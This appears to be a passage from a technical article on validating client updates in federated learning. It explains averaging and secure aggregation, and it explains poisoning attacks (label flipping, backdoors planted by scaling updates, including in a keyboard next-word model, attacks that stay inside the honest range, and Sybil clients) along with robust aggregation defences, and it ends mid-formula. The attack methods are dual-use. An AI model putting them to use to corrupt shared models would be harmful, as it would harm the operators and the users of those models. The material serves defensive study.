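# Data Quality in Federated Learning: Validating Untrusted Client Updates and Measuring Confidence in the Learned Model

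## How federated learning works and why the server cannot inspect the data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Ordinary training requires first copying all the data to one place. In federated learning, a coordinating server instead sends the unfinished model to the data owners, called clients. Each client trains the model for a while on its own records and sends back an update, which is the change this training made to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The server combines the updates into a new version of the shared, or global, model and sends it back to the clients.

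Google uses federated learning to train models for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it for speech recognition, according to *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Organizations usually choose it for privacy and legal reasons. In NIST's example, a group of banks might want a shared fraud detector but be unable or unwilling to put their customers' transactions into one database.

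Keeping the data with the clients protects it but also hides its errors from the server. Whether a client trains on good data or on data with wrong units, mislabelled scans or deliberate forgeries, the server receives only a model update, a long list of numbers with no record of the data that produced it.

### One round, step by step

The name and the standard algorithm both come from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training proceeds in rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five steps:

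1. The server picks some clients from those that are eligible. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and so computes an update.
4. The server collects the updates. It may stop waiting for slow clients once enough have answered.
5. The server applies the combined update to the global model, and the next round can start.

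In step 3 the client splits its data into small batches. For each batch $b$ it computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest, and moves the weights $w$ a small step the opposite way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The client may go through its whole dataset several times before it reports back, which reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues regarded communication as the main constraint on phones, and their method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than one in which clients report after every gradient step.

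Steps 4 and 5 are federated averaging. If client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, the clients in the round hold $n$ examples between them, and client $k$ ends its local training with the weights $w^k_{t+1}$, then the new global model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

The server averages the clients' models, weighting each by its client's share of the data, so a hospital with 900 of the 1,000 scans in a round gets nine tenths of the weight. Because the weights add up to one, the server gets the same new model if it averages the changes $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$ and adds the average to the old model. Clients can therefore send either whole models or updates.

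McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of neural networks gives a useful model. They trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. In federated averaging, all the clients in a round start from the same weights, those of the global model.

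The formula includes no check that each $w^k_{t+1}$ comes from honest work or that each $n_k$ is a true count. McMahan and colleagues placed clients that "send corrupted updates" outside the scope of their paper. A decade later, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still lists deceitful updates, uneven data and outliers as weaknesses of plain averaging.

### Ten base stations and one weight

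For example, suppose ten base stations, the radio sites that connect phones to a mobile network, jointly train a model that forecasts traffic. All ten hold the same amount of data, so the weighted average is an ordinary mean. A real model has thousands or millions of weights, but we will follow just one.

In a certain round eight honest stations send these updates for the weight:

0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2

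They add up to 8.0, and their mean is 1.0. The operator has no reason to trust the other two stations. One or both might be faulty (honest, but with wrong data or computation) or hostile (deliberately harmful). If they send $x$ and $y$, the global weight moves by $(8 + x + y)/10$. If $x$ and $y$ are both near 1.0, this change stays close to the honest stations' mean. But the averaging rule sets no limit on $x$ or $y$, and the server cannot see the traffic measurements behind them.

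### Millions of phones or a handful of hospitals

How much the server can find out about a client depends a great deal on what sort of client it is. Researchers separate cross-device training, where the clients are phones or other gadgets, from cross-silo training, where they are organisations such as hospitals, banks or network operators. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) puts the number of clients at anything from two to some hundreds in the cross-silo case and beyond millions in the cross-device case. The typical figures that Avent and colleagues give are similar:

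| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | possibly all of them |
| Availability | a fraction at any time; 5% or more of those in a round drop out | nearly always there |
| Identity | the server cannot address a particular client | each client has a name |
| Return visits | a client probably takes part only once per training task | a client can take part in every round |

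The last two rows matter most for data quality. Someone can contact a hospital that sends strange updates and check its updates in the next round, whereas a phone that sends one won't return, and the server may never have been able to identify it.

In practice, organisations rely on this familiarity. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) conducted interviews between May and September 2025 with 21 people who work on cross-silo projects. All of them described projects run within established relationships and under legal contracts, with one trusted party coordinating. The contracts cover the training protocol, the data each side should bring, and penalties. Kuo and colleagues point out that these contracts let partners retaliate after an attack but do not defend against the attack itself. The contracts do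 even less about honest mistakes, because a partner that doesn't know its data is mislabelled will sign in good faith.

### Clients whose data differ for good reasons

If the training examples were dealt out to clients at random, each client's data would be a fair sample of the whole, and a model's error on that sample would equal, on average, its error on all the data. This is the "independent and identically distributed" (IID) case. Real clients collect their own data, so the distribution differs from client to client. Such data are called heterogeneous, or non-IID. McMahan and colleagues allow for the extreme case, in which one client's data are arbitrarily unrepresentative of the whole.

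Avent and colleagues list several ways in which this happens, and real datasets probably mix them:

- The inputs differ. People write the same word with a different slant and stroke.
- Some labels are common in one place and absent in another, as kangaroos are outside Australia and zoos.
- One label covers inputs that look different. Photographs of parked cars show snow in some regions and never in others.
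- One input deserves different labels, because the likeliest next word in a message depends on who is typing and where.
- Some clients simply hold far more data than others.

The mix of participating phones also changes over the day, because phones tend to become eligible at night, when they are charging. At any given hour, the server draws mostly on time zones where it is night.

The fourth item makes updates especially hard to judge. A client whose users really do label the same input differently sends an update much like one from a client with wrong labels. The ten stations have a milder version of this problem. Their honest updates range from 0.8 to 1.2 because they serve different neighbourhoods, and an honest station beside a football ground might send something well outside that range on match day. An update's distance from the others is some evidence of a fault, but it is weaker evidence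 when the clients' data are heterogeneous.

Practitioners have no clear way to tell how heterogeneous their data is. One interviewee told Kuo and colleagues that CT scans differ between hospitals in how long the technician waits between injections of contrast dye, a detail unlikely to appear in a data specification. The researchers note that, outside simulations, it is hard to tell whether heterogeneity is causing a model to perform poorly. Their interviewees worried mostly about data volume, because partners who contribute little data gain the most from the shared model.

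### What secure aggregation hides

In the setup described so far, the server doesn't receive the clients' data, but it does receive each client's update. Many systems hide the individual updates from the server too, because an update can reveal the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues observe that for a simple model that records only which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient correspond to exactly the words the user typed.

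Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives the server the sum of the clients' updates without revealing any individual update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a version designed for phones. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

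Two of the stations, for example, have updates of 0.8 and 1.2. They write these in tenths, as 8 and 12, and do all sums modulo 1,000, so counting restarts at zero after 999. The pair agrees on a random mask, 537. The first station sends 8 + 537 = 545. The second sends 12 − 537 = −525, which is 475 modulo 1,000. Neither number alone reveals anything about the update inside it, since any update was equally likely to produce it. Their sum is 1,020, which is 20 modulo 1,000, or 2.0 in the original units. With ten stations there are 45 pairs, and each station applies nine masks.

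A client that drops out partway through would leave its masks uncancelled. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client split its secret key into shares and give them to the other clients beforehand, so that enough of the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks. With 1,024 clients and updates of about a million entries, the whole protocol required only 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates unmasked.

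Secure aggregation makes bad data much harder to detect. Without it, the server in the example receives ten numbers and can at least notice that one of them is odd, but with it the server receives only their total. That total would be 10.0 if the two untrusted stations both sent 1.0, and also if one sent −4 and the other 6. The protocol also doesn't check whether an update makes sense, since the masks cancel whatever the values are, though cryptographers have since worked on proofs that a hidden update satisfies certain conditions.

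Some of the people Kuo and colleagues interviewed said their collaborations did not need such techniques. Servers in those collaborations can examine each update individually, although they still cannot examine the data.

### What nobody checks when nobody can look

People who build models normally spend a good deal of time looking at data, which a federated server cannot do directly. Avent and colleagues say this work includes running sanity checks, looking for outliers, labelling examples by hand, finding out why the model got a particular case wrong, and spotting bias in the training set.

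The parties first have to agree on data formats, where the problems are mundane. One of Kuo's interviewees, who works in finance, described a field that one party names "address" and another "location". Another said that many companies still keep their data in Excel sheets. Agreeing on names and file types is technically trivial, but organisations may need internal approval even to show each other a sample or a data model. In NIST's *Scalability Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Mat Weldon of the UK's Office for National Statistics expects the biggest obstacle to data quality to be aligning definitions "eyes-off", with no chance to troubleshoot by hand. Training can also continue despite a mismatch. If one base station logs signal strength on a different scale from the rest, its program still runs and produces an update.

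Labels are worse, because a wrong label is a perfectly valid entry. A check on formats would let it through.

A client that stores every record twice reports twice the true $n_k$ and gets twice the weight in the average. If, among the eight honest stations, the one that sends 1.2 had accidentally doubled its file and its update stayed the same, the mean would rise only from 1.00 to about 1.02. But a client could just as easily claim a count a hundred times too high, and the server cannot check it without seeing the records. Two hospitals that treated the same patient may also both train on that patient's scan, and neither can tell.

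NIST's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, also published by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2024), describes the difficulty largely through interviews with winners of the UK-US PETs Prize Challenges. This government competition in privacy-enhancing technologies required contestants to train models for detecting financial crime or responding to public health emergencies, using data split among several holders, with end-to-end privacy guarantees. Sikha Pentyala of the University of Washington Tacoma, one of the winners, said that federated learning research deals almost entirely with training, while data scientists in practice spend much of their time cleaning data, handling missing values and choosing features. Very little work exists on how to do this when people at one site cannot see another site's data.

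On the harder problem of intent, NIST writes in the same post that there is often no observable difference between a malicious participant and an honest one with poor data. Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool, also winners, add that the server has no benchmark for judging a client, because it has no correct answer to compare against and even honest clients' updates differ. An operator would want to repair a broken sensor and keep the station, but expel a saboteur. Avent and colleagues think that honest failures are generally less damaging than attacks but may well be more common, so a server that treats every odd update as an attack will probably throw out many honest clients.

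The competition did not test any of this. The organisers supplied clean datasets in an agreed format, identically distributed among the participants and free of invalid or poisoned records. They also did not require solutions to withstand Byzantine clients, which may send anything. This was a reasonable way to compare privacy techniques, but good results for privacy, accuracy and speed on clean data are weak evidence of how well the same system would handle "address" and "location" in the finance example.

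In 2024, NIST expected methods for validating hidden inputs to move from research into practice within a few years. The 2025 interviews showed more basic needs. Developers usually have only restricted access to a partner's machines, which makes debugging hard. Two interviewees from healthcare organisations doubted results from other sites even when no error had appeared. One platform builder described tools for catching "silent" errors, where training finishes normally but something is wrong.

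### Three questions about confidence

An operator who asks how much confidence to place in a federated system may mean any of three questions, and an answer to one can be useless for the others.

The question of whether an update is sound comes up in every round, before the server averages the updates. For the ten stations, the question is whether $x$ and $y$ result from honest training on correct data. The evidence is limited to what the server can observe about updates, and under secure aggregation it can observe almost nothing about any single one.

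In the workflow that Avent and colleagues describe, the models that circulate during training make no live predictions. To decide whether a model is good enough to release, engineers first evaluate the candidates on standard datasets or on held-out clients, which took no part in training. The chosen model then goes through manual quality checks, a trial against its predecessor on some devices, and a gradual rollout that the engineers can reverse. A model can fail these tests even if all ten updates are sound. For example, if all ten stations are in cities, it may predict poorly in the countryside. Conversely, a bad update may go unnoticed because averaging dilutes it enough that the model still performs well, or because a hostile client designed the damage to appear only on inputs that the test doesn't contain.

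A model that forecasts correctly 95 times out of 100 is accurate enough to release by most standards, but that figure does not show which five forecasts are wrong. An operator who wants to switch off a station tonight to save power, because the model forecasts no traffic there, needs to know how far to trust that particular forecast.

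## How bad data and false updates change the shared model

A client can damage the shared model through the data it trains on or the update it sends. A client with wrong labels or a broken sensor runs the training program correctly, but on bad data. Even a client with perfect data can send a bad update because of a numerical error, a crashed device or a faulty connection, which *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) names as innocent causes. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data but runs the program as prescribed. In model poisoning, the attacker skips honest training and sends an update of its own choosing.

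Some attackers try to make the model useless for everyone, which an ordinary accuracy test will reveal. Others want errors only on inputs they choose, and try to keep the model accurate on all other inputs because the operator is more likely to release a model that passes its tests.

Averaging passes all of this on to the shared model, because it gives each update a fixed share of the result whatever the update contains. If the two untrusted base stations both send −9, the ten updates add up to 8 − 18 = −10, and the mean falls from 1.0 to −1.0. The global weight moves as far as the honest updates alone would have moved it, but in the opposite direction. If the two stations both send 0.8 instead, the mean is 0.96 and their updates don't stand out, because one of the honest stations also sent 0.8.

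A single hostile client can control the average of all the updates. If the other nine updates add up to 9.0, a client that wants a mean of −1.0 sends −19. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no linear combination of updates can withstand even one Byzantine client. Changing the weights doesn't help, since a client with a tenth of the usual weight can send a number ten times as large.

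### Wrong labels and broken sensors

A classifier learns from an image by raising its score for the label on file and lowering its scores for the other labels. With the usual loss function, the push on the score of label $c$ is proportional to

$$y_c - p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model currently gives to $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the label on file and 0 for all others. Take a photograph of an airplane to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 for "airplane" and 0.1 for "bird". If the label on file is right, training pushes the airplane score up by 0.1 units. If someone has labelled the photograph "bird", training pushes the airplane score down by 0.9 units, so the wrong label pulls nine times as hard as the right one.

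If a tenth of the airplanes in the clients' data are labelled "bird", the model will tend to settle near 90% "airplane" and 10% "bird", where the effect of nine correct labels on training exactly balances the effect of one wrong label. It still classifies clear photographs correctly, though with less confidence than it should, and it may get borderline photographs wrong. Real training is messier, partly because large networks can memorise individual wrong labels.

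Accidental errors do the most harm when many clients make the same ones. If one hospital mislabels scans at random, the correct labels from the other hospitals outnumber its mistakes. If all the hospitals use the same software and it swaps two diagnosis codes, averaging their updates keeps the full effect of the swap, and the error doesn't make any hospital's update stand out from the rest.

A sensor fault can change the size of an update as well as its direction. In a simple forecasting model, the update is proportional to the gap between the recorded value and the forecast. A base station whose counter reads ten times too high might then send 10 instead of 1.0. If the second untrusted station works properly and sends 1.0, the mean is (8 + 1 + 10)/10 = 1.9 instead of 1.0. A counter stuck at one plausible reading is harder to notice because its updates can have an ordinary size, but they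 push the forecast for that station towards a flat line.

### Label flipping

A hostile client can mislabel its training data. In label flipping, it relabels every training example of one class as another. It doesn't need to know anything about the model or change the training software. The false labels don't need to be plausible either because, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out, the victim cannot see the attacker's training data.

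*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of data poisoning using two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The experiments split the training images at random among 50 clients, drew five clients per round and ran for 200 rounds. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs, the hostile clients labelled all their dogs as cats. Recall, the share of real dogs that the finished model recognised as dogs, fell by 8 percentage points when 10% of the clients were hostile, by 25 points at 20% and by nearly 50 points at 30%. At 40%, the model recognised no dogs.

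Even then, overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because dogs make up a tenth of the test images and a model that predicts "cat" too often also misses fewer real cats. With 10% of the clients hostile, the attack changed the recall of the uninvolved classes by at most a third of a percentage point. An operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack, especially with a hundred classes instead of ten.

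When the hostile clients stopped before round 75, the model recovered and generally finished as well as one that nobody had attacked. When they started at round 75, the outcome depended largely on which clients took part in the last round. If that round included at least one hostile client, recall was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if it had none. If five of 50 clients are hostile and each round draws five clients at random, about 42% of rounds include at least one hostile client.

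An attacker can raise the odds that its phones are selected for training by keeping them plugged in all day. Most phones are eligible only at night, so hostile phones compete with few honest ones during the day. When Tolpegin and colleagues made hostile clients more available than honest ones late in training, and at least 10% of all clients were hostile, recall could fall by more than 20 points.

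### Backdoors, and how to cancel the averaging

Label flipping makes the model fail on a whole class, which a test can detect by reporting each class separately. A backdoor is harder to find because the model gives the wrong output only when the input contains a trigger. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, trained image classifiers to classify cars with racing stripes as birds while still recognising other cars correctly. They also trained a keyboard model to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word. These triggers occur in ordinary photographs and text, so the attacker doesn't need to alter anyone's input after training.

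Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who tries to plant a backdoor by mixing triggered examples into its training data has little success, because averaging dilutes the update and later rounds overwrite what remains. They therefore had the attacker scale up its update before sending it, a method they call model replacement.

With $m$ equally weighted clients, the server adds the average of their updates $\Delta_k$ to the old model $w_t$. Suppose that client $m$ wants the new global model to be $w^*$, which it has trained to do the normal task and respond to the trigger. Solving for its own update gives

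$$\Delta_m = m\,(w^* - w_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\Delta_k$$

The attacker doesn't know the other clients' updates, but late in training these are small and point in different directions, so their sum is close to zero. The attacker can therefore send just $m(w^* - w_t)$. The server divides this by $m$, which leaves the change the attacker wanted.

In the ten-station example, suppose training has nearly finished and the nine honest updates add up to about 0. A hostile station that wants to shift the weight by 0.3 sends 3.0, and the server's division by ten turns this back into 0.3. If the server scales the hostile update by some other factor, the attacker multiplies the intended shift by the inverse of that factor. An attacker who doesn't know the factor can increase the multiplier from round to round and check whether the backdoor shows up in the global model it receives.

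For the image task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 100 clients with heterogeneous data, ten per round. For the keyboard task, they treated 83,293 Reddit users as clients, with 100 per round. In both tasks, the attacker multiplied its update by 100. After one hostile client took part in one round, the global model responded to the trigger almost 100% of the time, and its accuracy on the normal task did not fall. Data poisoning by one client in one round did not introduce the backdoor.

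The difference was also large when hostile clients took part repeatedly. On the image task, an attacker who controlled the updates from 1% of clients did as well as one who poisoned the data of 20%. On the keyboard task, eight hostile clients out of 80,000 were enough for the backdoor to work half the time. The paper's introduction gives 400 as the number needed for data poisoning, but its results section gives 2.5% of clients, which would be about 2,000. On either figure, an attacker who controlled the updates needed far fewer clients than one who controlled only the data.

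After the attack, honest training gradually erodes the backdoor, at a rate that depends on the trigger. Cars in front of a striped wall worked better as triggers than green cars did, and unusual sentences worked better than common ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars and common sentences resemble honest clients' own data, so honest updates overwrite the backdoor. In the keyboard model, 94% of the weights represent individual words, and a client changes only the weights for words its user typed. If the trigger uses rare words, few clients change the weights for those words.

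A server that can see each client's update can easily spot one that has been multiplied by 100. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested two ways for an attacker to avoid detection. The attacker can add a term to its training loss that penalises unusual updates, or it can train normally and scale the update only up to the largest size that the server accepts. Under secure aggregation the attacker needs neither method, because the server sees only the sum of the updates.

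### Updates that stay inside the honest range

Baruch and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need large updates to corrupt the shared model. They considered servers that use robust aggregation as a defense, such as taking the median value for each weight. The attacker uses the data on the clients it controls to estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values for each weight. All its clients then send the same value, $\mu + z\sigma$, with $z$ as large as the server's rule allows.

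Baruch and colleagues give a worked example in which 24 of 50 clients are hostile. A majority takes 26, so the attacker needs two honest clients whose values happen to lie further out than its own. The middle value is then the attacker's. The example takes $z = 1.75$ from a table of the normal distribution. This looks slightly optimistic, because it counts the two outlying clients as a share of all 50, although only 26 are honest. Among 26 honest clients, about one will lie beyond $1.75\sigma$. To expect two, the attacker has to settle for a $z$ of about 1.4, which still shifts every weight of the model considerably.

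The room for this manoeuvre shrinks quickly as the number of hostile clients falls. Two hostile stations out of ten would need four of the eight honest stations to send values further out than theirs, and they can only count on that if they send the honest mean. But an attacker can do harm without capturing the middle value. Baruch and colleagues report that 20% hostile clients were enough to cut a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%, and to plant backdoors without hurting accuracy. Their attack shifts many weights slightly in every round. In the ten-station example, the two stations that send 0.8 take only 0.04 off the mean, but after 25 rounds the weight would be 1.0 behind, unless the honest stations' later updates made up the difference.

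In these experiments, each client received a random share of the same data, so the honest updates were very similar. False updates should be easier to hide when clients' data is heterogeneous, because honest updates then vary more.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tailored the attack to the server's rule for combining updates. In every round, the attacker works out which way the global model would move without an attack, then looks for updates that will push it as far as possible in the opposite direction once the server has applied its rule. Here the honest stations' updates would raise the weight, so the attacker tries to lower it. If the server takes a plain mean, the attacker does more damage the lower the number it sends. If the server discards extreme values, the attacker does best with a number at the lower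 edge of the honest range, such as 0.8.

Fang and colleagues tested this against several robust rules on four datasets. One was Krum, which adopts the single update closest to its neighbours. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack raised the error of a model trained with Krum from 11% to 75%. The attacker did not always need to know the server's rule, because updates designed to defeat one rule also did damage under others, though to varying degrees. In some of the tests, the attacker could also see the honest clients' data and models, which Fang and colleagues describe as an upper limit on the threat.

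The attack did not contradict the robust rules' mathematical guarantees, which describe how fast the error shrinks as clients hold more data but leave out constant factors. Models with errors of $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $100/\sqrt{n}$ satisfy the same guarantee, but in practice the first might be excellent and the second useless.

Robust rules did help against simpler attacks. Fang and colleagues found that label flipping had limited success against them, so an attacker facing such a rule probably has to alter the update itself, which requires control over the client's software.

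### Many clients with one owner, and clients that do no work

Averaging gives weight to clients, and the server may not know who controls them. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many clients. If the attacker in the example runs two stations and both send 0.8, the mean is 0.96. If it registers 24 stations that all send 0.8, there are 32 clients and the mean is (8 + 19.2)/32 = 0.85. None of the values is unusual, and the eight honest stations are now in the minority.

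Sybils also make model replacement harder to notice. When a round included several clients controlled by the same attacker, Bagdasaryan and colleagues split the backdoored update among them, so that the parts added up to the whole. A limit on the size of each update still restricts such an attacker, but its maximum total influence grows with the number of clients it can register.

Free-riders are clients that want the finished model without contributing to it. P V and colleagues list them among the threats to a model's performance, along with poisoning and attacks on the communication channel. A free-rider might send an update of zero. If both untrusted stations do this, the mean is 8/10 = 0.8, so the model still moves in the right direction but learns more slowly. A free-rider could also copy the previous round's change to the global model, which would look more like a real update. Either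 way, the operator believes that the model learned from ten stations' traffic data when only eight contributed. This hardly matters if the neighbourhoods are much alike, but if they differ, the model may be badly wrong about one whose station never trained.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks need less information, or go after properties that older defences did not protect. Li and colleagues combined an attack on accuracy with one on fairness between groups. Hostile clients reverse a sensitive attribute in their data, such as the recorded gender, and also add random noise to their updates. One of the fairness measures is the gap between two groups in how often the model gives a favourable answer:

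$$\left|\,P(M(x)=1 \mid a=0) - P(M(x)=1 \mid a=1)\,\right|$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's answer and $a$ marks the group. If a model approves loans for 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. In one version of the attack, every hostile client does both things. In the other, some reverse the attribute and the rest add noise. Li and colleagues report that existing defences failed to resist the attack, including combinations of one defence for accuracy with another for fairness.

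Many earlier attacks rely on hostile clients sharing information, for instance to estimate the honest average together. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes this requirement. Each hostile client uses its own data and the global models that the server sends to everyone. It doesn't contact the other hostile clients, see anyone else's update or know the server's rule.

The client first trains honestly. It then uses the global model's past changes from round to round to estimate how far honest clients differ from each other. For each weight, it takes the median of the past changes and adds four times their typical deviation from that median. The length of the resulting vector sets the size of a harmful step, which the client adds to its honest result in an opposing direction. If a weight had changed by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in five rounds, the median would be 1.0, the typical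 deviation 0.1 and the value for that weight 1.4. A change of that size would be obvious in a model with one weight, but in a model with millions, honest updates are already far apart, so a step of ordinary total length does not stand out.

Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets with 20% of clients hostile. On MNIST, it cut accuracy by 7 to 81 percentage points, depending on the defence. Only FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes from a small reference dataset, consistently withstood the attack. With 5% hostile clients, the attack defeated five of the defences, while the older attacks needed 20% for a similar effect. It also worked in a simulation with 50,000 clients, where the server drew 500 per round. The clients' data were identically distributed by default, except in one dataset of human movements. When the researchers made one of the other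 datasets more heterogeneous, the model became less accurate even without an attack, so the attack had less accuracy left to reduce.

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a second attack, based on the observation that every robust rule draws some kind of boundary around the updates it trusts. Some rules discard updates outside the boundary, and others only reduce their weight. The hostile clients estimate the centre of the trusted region from the server's previous update, choose a starting point according to the type of boundary, and then reverse the signs of some of that point's entries. The experiments simulated 1,000 clients (3,400 for Fashion-MNIST), drew a tenth of them per round and ran for 2,000 rounds. The table gives the share of test images that the finished model got wrong under plain averaging and five robust defences. All three datasets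 have ten classes, so random guessing gives an error of about 90%.

| Server's rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72% | 32% | 90% |
| Median | 38% | 24% | 84% |
| Multi-Krum | 14% | 13% | 46% |
| SignGuard | 8% | 17% | 79% |
| RoseAgg | 2% | 12% | 20% |
| FLAME | 2% | 11% | 18% |

FLAME was one of the five defences that Mouri and colleagues broke with 5% hostile clients, though it looks like the best choice here. In Zhao's own comparison, it also failed against FedPerturb, a 2023 attack that left the CIFAR-10 model with a 77% error rate. Surviving one attack is therefore not a good enough reason to pick a defence. It is also hard to tell from these results how many hostile clients a system can tolerate, because Zhao and colleagues state only that the attacker controls less than half of the clients.

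### How many hostile clients should an operator expect?

Most of these experiments give the attacker a large share of the clients, often 10% or 20%. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021, published 2022), Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues question whether this ever happens in practice. They argue that hostile clients make up a very small share of those in production systems, and that simple defences are then enough. According to Mouri and colleagues, Shejwalkar's team also considers attacks by coordinated clients impractical, because coordination is expensive and risks detection.

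When the server limits the size of updates, the damage hostile clients can do grows in proportion to their share. Suppose a server averages 1,000 updates to one weight, honest clients send 1.0 on average, and the server cuts any update larger than 2 in magnitude down to that size. The most harmful value one hostile client can send is then −2, which makes the mean (999 − 2)/1,000 = 0.997. With 200 hostile clients, the mean falls to (800 − 400)/1,000 = 0.4. With this limit in place, it is hard to see how a very small share of hostile clients could ruin the whole model.

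Without such a limit, the argument is much weaker. A single client in 1,000 can send −1,999 and turn the mean into −1.0. Mouri and colleagues read Shejwalkar as concluding that plain averaging alone protects real systems, and they reject that conclusion. Whether plain averaging is enough depends on what the attacker controls. Experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues support the conclusion for data poisoning, which needed about 20% of the clients on their image task, but contradict it for attackers who can rewrite their updates, since eight clients in 80,000 were enough for a working backdoor.

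Critics also doubt that the hostile share must be small. Hijacking 20% of a million phones means controlling 200,000 devices, but an attacker can imitate phones instead. Mouri and colleagues cite two earlier attacks, MPAF and PoisonedFL, that use fake clients, which an attacker can run cheaply on emulators or virtual machines. They add that checking that each client is a genuine device may catch the fakes. Their own scenario is malware that spreads to real phones and poisons training on each one separately, without a command server that investigators could find and shut down. The attacker would not need to coordinate the phones but would still have to infect them, and even a 5% share of a million phones is 50,000 devices. Mouri and colleagues support the scenario with examples of malware built for other purposes, not with a recorded attack on federated learning.

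We think rare inputs are a stronger objection. The arithmetic above assumes that honest clients pull the weight back towards the right value, but they can only do this for inputs that they have. A small share of hostile clients can therefore supply most or all of the examples of a sufficiently unusual input. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes edge-case attacks, which use examples from the thin tail of the data distribution, and warns that they could be dangerous in self-driving cars even though they affect few inputs. Bagdasaryan's striped walls are a similar case, because only the attacker had images with the trigger in those experiments.

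*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls backdoor attacks by model replacement less realistic in practical systems, because they assume a stronger attacker who acts when the model is nearly finished. It adds that a backdoor from a single client may fade over the following rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw this happen with common triggers, but their backdoors often lasted for many rounds, and a model released during that time would still contain the backdoor.

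The small-share argument also applies mainly to phones. In a consortium of ten hospitals, one compromised member is already 10% of the clients. Mouri and colleagues consider coordinated attacks unrealistic there because each organisation has its own security team and breaking into several is very difficult. Yet most of their experiments simulate this cross-silo setting with a fifth of the clients hostile. For a consortium, it seems more sensible to plan for a single bad member, which is at least as likely to be faulty as hostile.

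Experiments can't settle the dispute while their results depend so heavily on the setup. In Zhao's comparison, Baruch's 2019 attack had almost no effect on MNIST, where the error rate was at most 7% under any aggregation rule. On CIFAR-10, the same attack led to error rates of 68% under plain averaging, 83% under Multi-Krum and 11% under SignGuard. Testing on MNIST alone would make the attack look harmless. *SoK* (2025) is an effort to benchmark poisoning attacks and defences for federated learning, but P V and colleagues found in 2026 that studies still differ in their datasets, ways of dividing the data, attack settings and measures. These differences make it hard to compare methods or judge how they would perform in real systems.

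## Combining updates so that a few bad ones matter less

A single client can shift a plain average by any amount, so researchers have looked for rules that limit the influence of outliers, known as robust aggregation. If eight of the ten base stations send honest updates of 0.8 to 1.2 and the other two send −9, the plain mean is −1.0, while most robust rules return something close to the honest mean of 1.0. The rules differ in what the server has to know beforehand, and all of them become less reliable when honest updates vary widely.

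### Limiting the size of each update

Norm clipping shortens any update whose length exceeds a threshold $C$ and keeps its direction:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right)$$

With a single weight, an update's length is its absolute value. If $C$ is 2, each −9 becomes −2 and the mean is (8 − 4)/10 = 0.4. The weight now moves in the right direction, but less than half as far as it should.

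The method assumes that the server knows roughly how large honest updates are. These tend to shrink as training proceeds, so a threshold that suits the first rounds lets an attacker send updates much larger than the honest ones in the last rounds. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that fixed thresholds help against some attacks but are useless or harmful against others.

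Centred clipping limits each update's distance from an estimate $v$ of the honest clients' average update. The server can use the previous round's result as $v$.

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (\Delta_k - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_k - v\|}\right)$$

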